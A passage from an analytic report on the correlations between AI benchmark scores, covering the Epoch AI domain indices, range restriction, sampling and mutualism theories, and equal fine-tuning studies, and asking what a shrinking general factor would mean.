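Residual correlations are also a poor way to track change, because the amount of variance left over differs between periods. The first component left 8% of the variance in period II but 23% in period III. If the benchmarks have equal weights and equally variable residuals, the ordinary correlation is approximately

r = share + residual correlation × (1 − share).

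The table applies this to the pairs for which Krakauer gives both values. The last column shows the correlation each pair would have in period III if range restriction were the only change, and the spread of general ability had narrowed just enough to explain the fall in the average correlation.

| Pair | Residual correlation, II and III | Ordinary correlation, II | Ordinary correlation, III | Range restriction alone, III |
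|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH and GPQA Diamond | +0.92, +0.13 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| GSM8K and HumanEval | +0.41, +0.32 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| HumanEval and GPQA Diamond | −0.48, −0.54 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K and GPQA Diamond | −0.74, −0.77 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

The ordinary correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond probably fell the most, even though their residual correlation looked stable. For three of the four pairs, the ordinary correlation ended up at about the level expected from range restriction. This should happen when the residual correlation is stable, because range restriction affects only the general part of the scores.

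Only the residual correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell by much more than that. The drop is about two standard errors by Fisher's formula, so a change this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time if this were the only pair tested. But it is the largest change among the ten pairs Krakauer reports, each estimated from seven models per period, and one change of this size among ten would not be surprising. The evidence that competition mathematics and graduate-level science became less closely related in 2024 is therefore suggestive at best.

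### Coding and science scores from 2024 to 2026

Amin covers more recent models. He finds a correlation of 0.72 between SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) and GPQA Diamond across 34 models from ten developers. The developers reported most of the scores themselves. The correlation is close to Epoch AI's 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories.

Amin also has scores for nine of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Those scores correlate at 0.89 with GPQA Diamond and at 0.65 with SWE-bench Verified. Two tests of expert knowledge should correlate more strongly with each other than with a coding test, but nine models are too few to establish that the two correlations differ.

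Dividing Amin's published scores by the models' year of public release gives the following results.

| Release year | Models | Standard deviation on SWE-bench Verified | Correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7 | 10.3 points | 0.02 (−0.75 to 0.76) |
| 2025 | 18 | 10.5 points | 0.59 (0.16 to 0.83) |
| 2026, to March | 9 | 1.8 points | 0.02 (−0.65 to 0.68) |
| All | 34 | 17.1 points | 0.72 (0.51 to 0.85) |

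Neither the apparent rise in the correlation in 2025 nor its apparent collapse in 2026 is credible. The interval for 2024 covers nearly every possible value. Amin counts five models from before 2025 but does not name them, and there are seven by release date. He suggests that their coding scores, which run from 16.8 to 49.0%, span too narrow a range for a link with science scores to appear. But the scores in 2024 varied about as much as those in 2025, so this explanation fails.

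Two doubtful entries are a more likely cause. The table lists DeepSeek V3 at 75.9% on GPQA Diamond, above the 71.5% of DeepSeek R1, which DeepSeek built by training V3 to reason. It also lists the older DeepSeek V2.5 at 66.2%, above GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although V2.5 solved only 16.8% of the software problems. If both GPQA Diamond scores were 20 points lower, the correlation for 2024 would be 0.41.

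The 2026 value has a different problem. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a score near 78% has a random error of about 1.8 points. That is as large as the full spread of the nine models' scores, so the benchmark is saturated and its scores would not correlate with those on other benchmarks.

The correlation across all 34 models is higher than in any single year because later models are better on both benchmarks. When Amin added five models from April 2026, it rose to 0.75. He predicts that it will stay above 0.5 on any panel of more than 30 leading models until May 2027. On a panel that mixes several years of releases, the correlation could easily stay above 0.5 even if coding and science scores had become unrelated among models released around the same time.

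### Slopes within each laboratory

Amin also fitted a separate line for each developer with at least four models. The slope is the points gained on GPQA Diamond for each point gained on SWE-bench Verified. Google's slope is 1.15 and DeepSeek's is 0.23. Amin regards this fivefold difference as a measure of how well each laboratory's training methods transfer from one ability to the other.

The difference depends on a few scores. Without Gemini 2.0 Flash, the weakest of five Google models, Google's slope falls to 0.57. Lowering the two doubtful DeepSeek scores by 20 points would raise DeepSeek's slope to 0.59. Together, these two changes would remove the difference.

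A slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two scores' standard deviations, so it also depends on how far each score has moved. In the published figures, DeepSeek's coding score rose by 58 points over four models while its science score rose by 14, so the slope is shallow even though the two scores correlate at 0.93.

Within each of the four laboratories, the correlation is about 0.87 or higher. Amin thinks this reflects something in each laboratory's recipe beyond the shared effects of scale. But each laboratory has only four to ten models, and most new releases beat the old ones on both tests. Any two rising series correlate strongly, so these correlations are weak evidence that coding and science depend on the same ability.

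Differences between laboratories are more informative. Amin uses the overall line to predict each model's science score from its coding score, then measures how far the actual score is above or below the line. Google's main models average 5.5 points above the line and Anthropic's average 6.9 points below it, so Claude models are relatively stronger at coding. Individual releases vary widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is 13.1 points below the line, while Claude Opus 4.6 is 3.5 points above it.

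Test settings can also shift a model's position relative to the line by several points. GPT-5.4 goes from 1.8 points below the line to 6.0 above it when it reasons for longer, with no further training. The table gives the same coding score for both settings, so the shift comes entirely from the science score. One of the two coding scores may have been copied from the other. A trend in the correlation could therefore come from a change in which settings developers report.

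### Domain-specific indices

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how it calculates them. For the mathematics index, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty D and slope α from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability C from its mathematics scores alone. It chooses the C that makes

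sum of (observed score − S(α × (C − D)))²

as small as possible over the mathematics benchmarks, apart from a small penalty on extreme values. S is the same S-shaped curve as in the general index. The software engineering index works the same way. The cybersecurity index starts from a separate fit with 34 extra benchmarks, because the general index includes almost none from that field.

If a model has a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160, it does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI calculates a domain index only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two of the domain's benchmarks. With only two benchmarks, a strong result on one could raise the whole index.

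Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest general index at the time, 166, and a record score of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 167 despite a lower general index of 164.

GPT-6 Astra's two domain indices are six points apart. Based on the benchmark slopes in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, six extra points would raise an expected score of 50% to 78% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope of 0.21, and to 62% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a list of work by the head of the team that produces the index, gives the pace of the leading models as 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so a six-point gap equals about five months of progress.

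By late October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 on the general index, two points higher than in September, although the model was the same. Scores can shift because Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a new fitting method in November, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) then reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. This instability is a reason for caution about the six-point gap in September.

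The divergence seems to persist in OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It came first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks from eleven fields including chip design, law and biology, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) rates it poor at software engineering.

Claude models have had the opposite profile for longer. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations score higher in software engineering, and lower in mathematics, than expected from their general index. The mathematics gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both score within one point of their general index. This agrees with Amin's result for Anthropic, though the two are not independent because both use SWE-bench Verified.

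Epoch AI cautions that the domain indices cannot show long-term trends. It scales each index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which makes every domain appear to progress about as fast as the general index. The choice of models matters because they were at opposite ends of the component that separates agent tasks from mathematics. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at software engineering for its general level, setting it to 130 in every domain hides that advantage and shifts the other models' gaps.

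### Why a gap is not a weak correlation

The index results describe gaps between a model's levels in different domains, while a correlation describes whether the models that lead in one domain also lead in another. Either can change without the other, as these invented indices for four models show.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding, first case | Coding, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 140 | 155 |
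| B | 155 | 145 | 165 |
| C | 160 | 150 | 150 |
| D | 165 | 155 | 160 |
| Average | 157.5 | 147.5 | 157.5 |
| Correlation with mathematics | – | 1 | 0 |

In the first case, every model scores ten points lower on coding than on mathematics, but the two rankings are identical and a general factor explains all the variation between models. In the second case, the average scores are equal and the correlation is zero. A headline about models being better at mathematics than at coding would fit only the first case, where the two abilities are perfectly correlated.

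In Krakauer's data, MATH scores rose almost four times as fast as MMLU scores, but MMLU's date-adjusted correlations with the other four benchmarks, including MATH, are all between 0.76 and 0.79.

Gaps do carry information about a correlation if they vary from model to model. Suppose that the mathematics and coding indices have the same standard deviation across models, s, and correlate at r. The gap between a model's two indices then has a standard deviation of

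s × √(2(1 − r)).

With s = 10 and r = 0.90, this is 4.5 points. If the gaps are normally distributed with an average of zero, nearly one model in five would have a gap of at least six points in either direction. GPT-6 Astra's profile is therefore compatible with a very strong correlation across a broad range of models.

The same profile is also compatible with a weak correlation. Among leading models, which are closer in ability, s might be only 4 points. If their gaps still have a standard deviation of 4.5 points, the correlation is 0.38. The same amount of specialisation can therefore make little difference in a broad sample but decide the ranking among leading models.

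To detect a change in the correlation, a researcher would need both indices for every model released in a given year, not just the gap for one model. Epoch AI's reports on GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models do not give a correlation by release year. The indices' scaling rules out comparisons of long-term progress but not this calculation, because stretching or shifting an index leaves its correlations unchanged. However, a model's index can rest on as few as two benchmarks, and the number of usable benchmarks changes from year to year. Years with fewer benchmarks would have noisier indices and therefore lower correlations, so the researcher would have to correct for that noise, and for the range of ability, before comparing years.

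## What could produce one dominant factor, and what would a decline mean?

Benchmark scores can correlate even if models have no general ability, so the size of the general factor does not show what causes it. A single ability could raise every score, or developers could be improving many separate abilities at once. Tests may also draw on overlapping skills, or gains in one ability may improve others. The factor could shrink under any of these explanations, but for different reasons.

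### One ability, or many improved together

In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI described two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes different work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on many abilities.

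The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict the next word of web text, yet beat specialised systems on many language tasks.

A contingent world can produce a very large general factor. Suppose that a developer's total effort adds the same amount to a model's score in every domain, and that its priorities add a separate, unrelated amount in each. If total effort has a standard deviation of 3 across developers and priorities have one of 1, scores in any two domains correlate at

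3² / (3² + 1²) = 0.90.

With four benchmarks, the first component would account for 92.5% of the total variance. It would measure how much work each developer had done rather than a general ability inside the model.

Burnham sees slight evidence for the contingent world in the component that separates Claude models from OpenAI's. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence, though he notes that such training could still generalise well.

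He proposes testing models on unusual tasks that they cannot have seen in training, then checking whether the scores correlate with the general factor. Such tasks are hard for outsiders to identify because they do not know what the training data contained. Another obstacle is that benchmarks on which leading models do badly tend to attract attention, which would make exceptions look more common than they are.

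Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) restates the two possibilities without choosing between them. It also reports two results that resemble Burnham's test. Models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers probably did not train them on. On MirrorCode, which involves writing large programs from scratch, models do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones.

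Both results are evidence against an extreme contingent world in which nothing carries over from one task to another. They are weaker evidence for a single ability, because unfamiliar puzzles and rare languages may require many of the same skills as familiar tasks.

Epoch AI also speculates that a single ability might be something like the length of text over which a model can reason coherently. The logarithm of METR's Time Horizons correlated closely with the general index until that measure saturated. But all the explanations predict that most benchmarks will correlate with an index built from many others.

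### Tests that draw on overlapping skills

In 1916, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed an alternative to Spearman's general factor. As *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains, his model assumes that the mind has many small elements, or bonds, and that each test samples some of them. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

A small example shows that this is enough. Suppose models differ in six unrelated skills, and each benchmark score is the sum of four of them.

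| Benchmark | Skills used |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Coding | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Knowledge | 1, 2, 5, 6 |

If each skill has a variance of 1, each score has a variance of 4. Any two benchmarks share two skills, so their covariance is 2 and their correlation is 2/4, or 0.50. The first component loads equally on all three benchmarks and accounts for 67% of the total variance, even though no single skill contributes to all three.

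In a larger version, each benchmark draws at random on a fraction p of a large pool of skills. Two benchmarks then share a fraction p² of the pool on average, and dividing this by p gives a typical correlation of p. To match Ilić and Gignac's average of 0.73, each benchmark would need about 73% of all the skills. This seems high, but every text benchmark requires a model to read a question, understand it and answer in the right form.

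Spearman's account treats the general factor as a cause of test performance, as do most theories of intelligence, according to Conway and colleagues. In a sampling theory, the factor is a consequence, a summary of scores that correlate for other reasons.

Process overlap theory, a modern version of sampling theory described in *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, adds that general processes, such as those of working memory, act as bottlenecks. A person can make up for one weak verbal process with another verbal process, but nothing makes up for a weak general process.

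For language models, following instructions could be a bottleneck of this kind. A model that cannot give answers in the required format will do badly on every benchmark, whatever it knows. Once all models can follow the format, they no longer differ in this skill, and the correlations between benchmarks should fall even though no model has become more specialised.

### Abilities that help one another grow

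The psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated by helping one another develop. Language helps children reason, for example, and reasoning helps them learn language. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that this theory, called mutualism, borrows its mathematics from models of animal populations. The growth rate of ability xᵢ is

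aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ(xᵢ/Kᵢ) × Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

The first term is growth that the ability would achieve alone, at a speed set by aᵢ and up to a limit Kᵢ. The second is help from the other abilities, where Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help that ability j gives to ability i. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

Suppose four abilities have unrelated and equally variable limits, and every M is 0.2. Adding the four equations shows that the total of the abilities is 2.5 times the total of the limits. Subtracting one equation from another shows that the difference between two abilities is 1/1.2, or 83%, of the difference between their limits. Mutual help therefore magnifies differences in overall level and shrinks differences between abilities.

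If each limit has a variance of 1, the first component has a variance of 2.5², or 6.25, and the other three have variances of 0.69 each. The first component therefore accounts for 75% of the total variance, compared with 25% if the abilities did not help one another. Lowering M to 0.1 weakens that help and reduces the first component's share to 45%.

Two studies offer some direct evidence for mutualism in people. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit and colleagues, 2017) reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom were tested twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than one with a general factor. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning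 in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) reports the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8.

The closest equivalent in language models is transfer, where training in one domain improves performance in another. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, training on instruction following improved performance in mathematics only in the Qwen models.

### What each explanation predicts for the trend

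| Explanation | What makes the factor large | What would make it shrink |
|---|---|---|
| One underlying ability | Models differ widely in it | Models become closer in ability, or tests depend on it less |
| Separate abilities improved together | Developers differ more in total effort than in priorities | Priorities diverge, or total effort becomes more equal |
| Overlapping skills | Tests share many skills on which models differ | Tests become narrower, or all models master the shared skills |
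| Mutual help | Gains in one ability carry over to others | Training improves single abilities with less carry-over |

None of the explanations requires the factor to grow or shrink over time, so a trend in its share of variance cannot distinguish between them. Their predictions differ more clearly for a new benchmark that no developer has prepared for. If there is one underlying ability, scores on the new benchmark should correlate with the general factor immediately. If the factor is entirely contingent on what developers work on, they should not correlate until developers start working on that kind of task. Under sampling theory, the correlation should depend on how many skills the new benchmark shares with the old ones.

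Krakauer similarly distinguishes a "mechanistic" factor, which comes from the models' shared architecture and training objective, from a "statistical" one, which comes from shared training text or steady progress over time. He proposes to tell them apart by checking whether the same benchmarks cluster in different periods. However, stable clusters could also arise if benchmarks keep testing the same overlapping skills or customers keep wanting the same things. An experiment that changes how models are trained is more informative.

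### Giving every model the same preparation

A model may do well on a benchmark because its training data contained many similar tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from training on the test questions themselves. They argue that training on similar tasks distorts comparisons between models, though they do not regard it as misconduct.

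Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove these differences. They used 61 open models released before 2025, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks covering language, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned a separate copy of every model on the same examples (up to 50,000) and then tested it on other questions.

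Kendall's tau measures how well two benchmarks agree. It is the fraction of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the fraction they put in opposite orders. The table compares the models before and after fine-tuning.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's tau | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| First component, all 61 models | 70% | 86% |
| Second component, all 61 models | 13% | 7% |
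| First component, 26 Qwen models | 74% | 93% |
| First component, 8 Pythia models | 61% | 89% |
| First component, 7 Yi models | 48% | 67% |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank 76% of model pairs the same way, and 0.76 means 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. The variance outside the first component fell from 30% to 14%, which suggests that about half of what looked like separate abilities came from unequal preparation.

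The general factor grew when every model received the same training for each task, so some models evidently learn more than others from the same examples, whatever the subject. This result also counts against the extreme view that the factor exists only because developers spread their effort evenly across tasks. If that were true, equal training should have weakened the factor.

Fine-tuning itself could have created this agreement, but a separate test makes that less likely. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models, before fine-tuning, predicted ordinary text written in 2025, after all the models had been released. For models without instruction tuning, the ranking on this test agreed closely with benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (a tau of 0.78).

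### What equal preparation leaves unexplained

Differences in the scale of the models' original training probably explain much of the remaining factor. Among models with published figures, training compute varies more than 5,000-fold, and scores on the first component rise with it. When Zhang and colleagues compared only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average tau was 0.19 before fine-tuning and 0.28 after. Benchmarks also agreed poorly on how to rank the seven Yi models, which had similar amounts of training compute, with a tau of 0.30 after fine-tuning. The first component for the Yi models explains 67% of the variance, but this overstates the agreement, because seven models and 24 unrelated benchmarks would give about 30% by chance.

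All eight Pythia models were trained on the same data, so they did not differ in preparation. Yet their average tau rose from 0.25 to 0.88, the largest gain of any family. This is probably because small models often score near chance until fine-tuning teaches them the task, so the differences between their earlier scores are mostly noise. Some of the improvement across all 61 models may therefore come from raising weak models above chance.

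Familiarity with a task's format also matters. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, without training, raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.61, more than a third of the improvement from fine-tuning. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports similar gains in agreement without using a separate training set. Its method trains each model on one example from the benchmark, then applies reinforcement learning to the remaining questions. Since this supplies little new information about the subject, part of the original disagreement was probably about how to answer rather than what the models knew.

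The choice of benchmarks also favoured agreement between rankings. Zhang and colleagues dropped five benchmarks on which many models failed to improve, and one whose ranking was negatively correlated with almost all the others. They attributed the negative correlation to an unusual prompt. Most of the 24 remaining benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, and none involved programming or agent tasks. The study therefore does not show whether equal preparation would remove the contrast between mathematics and agentic coding in recent models.

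Within the battery, though, domains became hard to tell apart after fine-tuning. The two mathematics benchmarks, MathQA and GSM8K, agreed with each other at 0.84, but MathQA agreed about as closely with a common-sense benchmark (0.85), as did GSM8K with medical questions (0.82).

*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) represents general ability and ability in each subject as directions in a shared space. Most subjects lie close to the general direction, but school and university mathematics and physics depart from it most clearly. The first component of the subject directions explains 37.6% of their variation. This figure describes how subjects differ from one another, so it is not comparable with a general factor's share of the variance in scores.

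### Is the factor weaker among abler people?

Spearman suggested in 1927 that mental tests correlate less strongly among people of high ability. Psychologists call this ability differentiation, or Spearman's law of diminishing returns. If a similar law held for language models, the general factor would shrink as the models improved, even if developers' priorities stayed the same.

*Spearman's law of diminishing returns* (Blum and Holling, 2017) combined 408 studies from 106 articles published over a century. On average, tests correlated less with each other and had lower loadings on the general factor as ability rose. The correlations and loadings also increased with age.

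*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes a study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren that gives an idea of the size of the effect. The researchers divided the pupils into high and low scorers on one test, then calculated the first component of the other tests in each group. They did this three times, splitting the pupils by a different test each time.

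| Test used to divide the pupils | First component, low scorers | First component, high scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal reasoning | 43.6% | 36.2% |
| Spatial relations | 52.9% | 46.2% |
| Numerical ability | 46.2% | 40.9% |

The differences are 5 to 7 percentage points, about half as large as the drop of 12 to 15 points between periods II and III in Krakauer's data. Comparing high scorers with low scorers is a better test than Wang's comparison of strong models with all models. If ability has a symmetric distribution, its upper and lower halves have the same spread, so range restriction should affect both equally.

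Other results are less consistent. *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* notes that only slightly more than half the studies in the meta-analysis directly confirmed the law. In *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, Arden and Plomin (2007) tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10 and transformed the scores to a normal distribution. The first component was larger in the low-ability group at every age, but the differences were mostly not significant.

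A test that is too easy can also create the effect, because able people's scores reach the ceiling, while one that is too hard does the opposite. Murray, Dixon and Johnson (2013), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, found that such artefacts can easily imitate both the law and its reverse. Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"*, objected that the studies supporting the law tended to use tests that separated able people poorly.

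Temporary problems can also strengthen correlations between test scores among low scorers. *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2020) simulated a disturbance, such as illness or low motivation, that affected some people more than others. Because it lowered all of a person's scores together, the general factor looked stronger in the low-scoring group. Failure to follow the answer format could have the same effect among weak language models.

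Newer methods avoid dividing people into groups. *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* describes a factor model with a squared term:

expected score = λg + qg².

A negative q means that extra general ability, g, adds less to the score when g is already high. With λ = 0.8 and q = −0.1, the curve has a slope of 1.0 at one standard deviation below the average and 0.6 at one standard deviation above it. But a test with a low ceiling also bends the curve this way, so this method too needs tests hard enough for the most able people.

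It is therefore doubtful that the law applies to language models, and Sha and Zhao's results do not fit it well either. If the general factor weakened steadily as ability increased, effective dimensionality would have risen throughout, but it fell first and then rose.

### What a smaller share could mean

The factor's share could fall because models are becoming more specialised, which is Krakauer's interpretation, or because they are becoming more similar. In the earlier example of a contingent world, total effort had a standard deviation of 3 and priorities had one of 1, which gave a correlation of 0.90. Doubling the differences in developers' priorities would lower the correlation to 9/13, or 0.69. Halving the differences in total effort instead would lower it to 2.25/3.25, also 0.69.

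The first change is specialisation by laboratories. The second is range restriction, caused by weaker developers catching up. The standard deviation on each benchmark would again distinguish them, rising by 14% in the first case and falling by 43% in the second.

A new training method can also lower the correlation for a while. Suppose that mathematics and knowledge scores each have a standard deviation of 10 points and correlate at 0.90. Half the models then adopt a method that adds 20 points in mathematics and nothing in knowledge. If adoption is unrelated to general ability, the variance in mathematics doubles from 100 to 200, while the covariance stays at 90. The correlation falls to 90/√(200 × 100), or 0.64.

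When the other half adopt the method, the correlation returns to 0.90. Long reasoning could have had a similar effect in late 2024, when some leading models used it and others did not. Each model's pattern of strengths would help to identify the cause of a decline. If laboratories are specialising, successive models from one developer should share the same strengths. If a new method is responsible, models that use it should resemble one another even across developers.

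Unequal preparation for particular benchmarks is harder to tell from real specialisation, because both leave a model unusually good at certain tests. Fine-tuning every model in each cohort before testing could help distinguish the two. If the older cohort's factor were larger only because its models were more evenly prepared, fine-tuning should remove most of the difference in factor size. But many commercial developers do not let outsiders fine-tune their models, so researchers cannot easily run this experiment on the leading ones.

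Developers may also keep changing how they prepare for benchmarks. *Leaderboard Incentives* models developers as competitors who choose how much to train for a benchmark, and proves that ordinary benchmarks have no stable outcome, because at least one developer can always gain by changing its choice. Tuning all the models before the test produces a stable outcome under mild conditions, with the models ranked by their underlying quality. Without this tuning, the smaller factors could shift from one cohort to the next as developers change which tests they prepare for.

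### Why a dominant factor is not general ability

Krakauer suggests that claims about progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be claims about how benchmark scores correlate. He takes the falling share in his data as a sign that AI is not moving towards AGI. But these correlations can't be calculated for a single model, because the general factor describes how models differ from one another. General ability in the ordinary sense is how many things one model can do and how well.

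A strong factor can appear even among weak models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, one component explained 89% of the variance among the eight Pythia models after equal preparation. The largest of them, with 12 billion parameters, had a lower overall score than the much smaller Gemma-2B.

The factor also leaves out tasks that every model fails. If all models score zero on a benchmark, the scores have no variance, so an analyst cannot standardise them and must drop the benchmark. Epoch AI's example of a task that did not seem within reach in August 2026 is guiding a less skilled technician through the repair of a broken factory machine. The first component could account for 95% of the variance in a battery while models still failed at many such tasks.

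Similarly, a weak factor does not show that models lack general ability. If every model in a group scored between 96 and 99% on a wide range of difficult benchmarks, and the small differences between their scores were unrelated from one benchmark to the next, there would be no general factor, even though every model did very well on all of them. Benchmark scores could also correlate weakly because models had different strengths, even if every model was highly capable in every domain.

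The benchmarks may also miss abilities that depend on tools. Krakauer compares testing today's models without code interpreters or search engines to testing a literate person who is not allowed to write. A weak factor in such tests would be poor evidence of how broadly capable the models are in normal use.

A strong factor also doesn't mean that progress in one domain will bring progress in the rest. In Burnham's contingent world, developers have to pay for each improvement separately. Scores could keep rising together for years, but only while developers had the money and training data to work on every domain at once.
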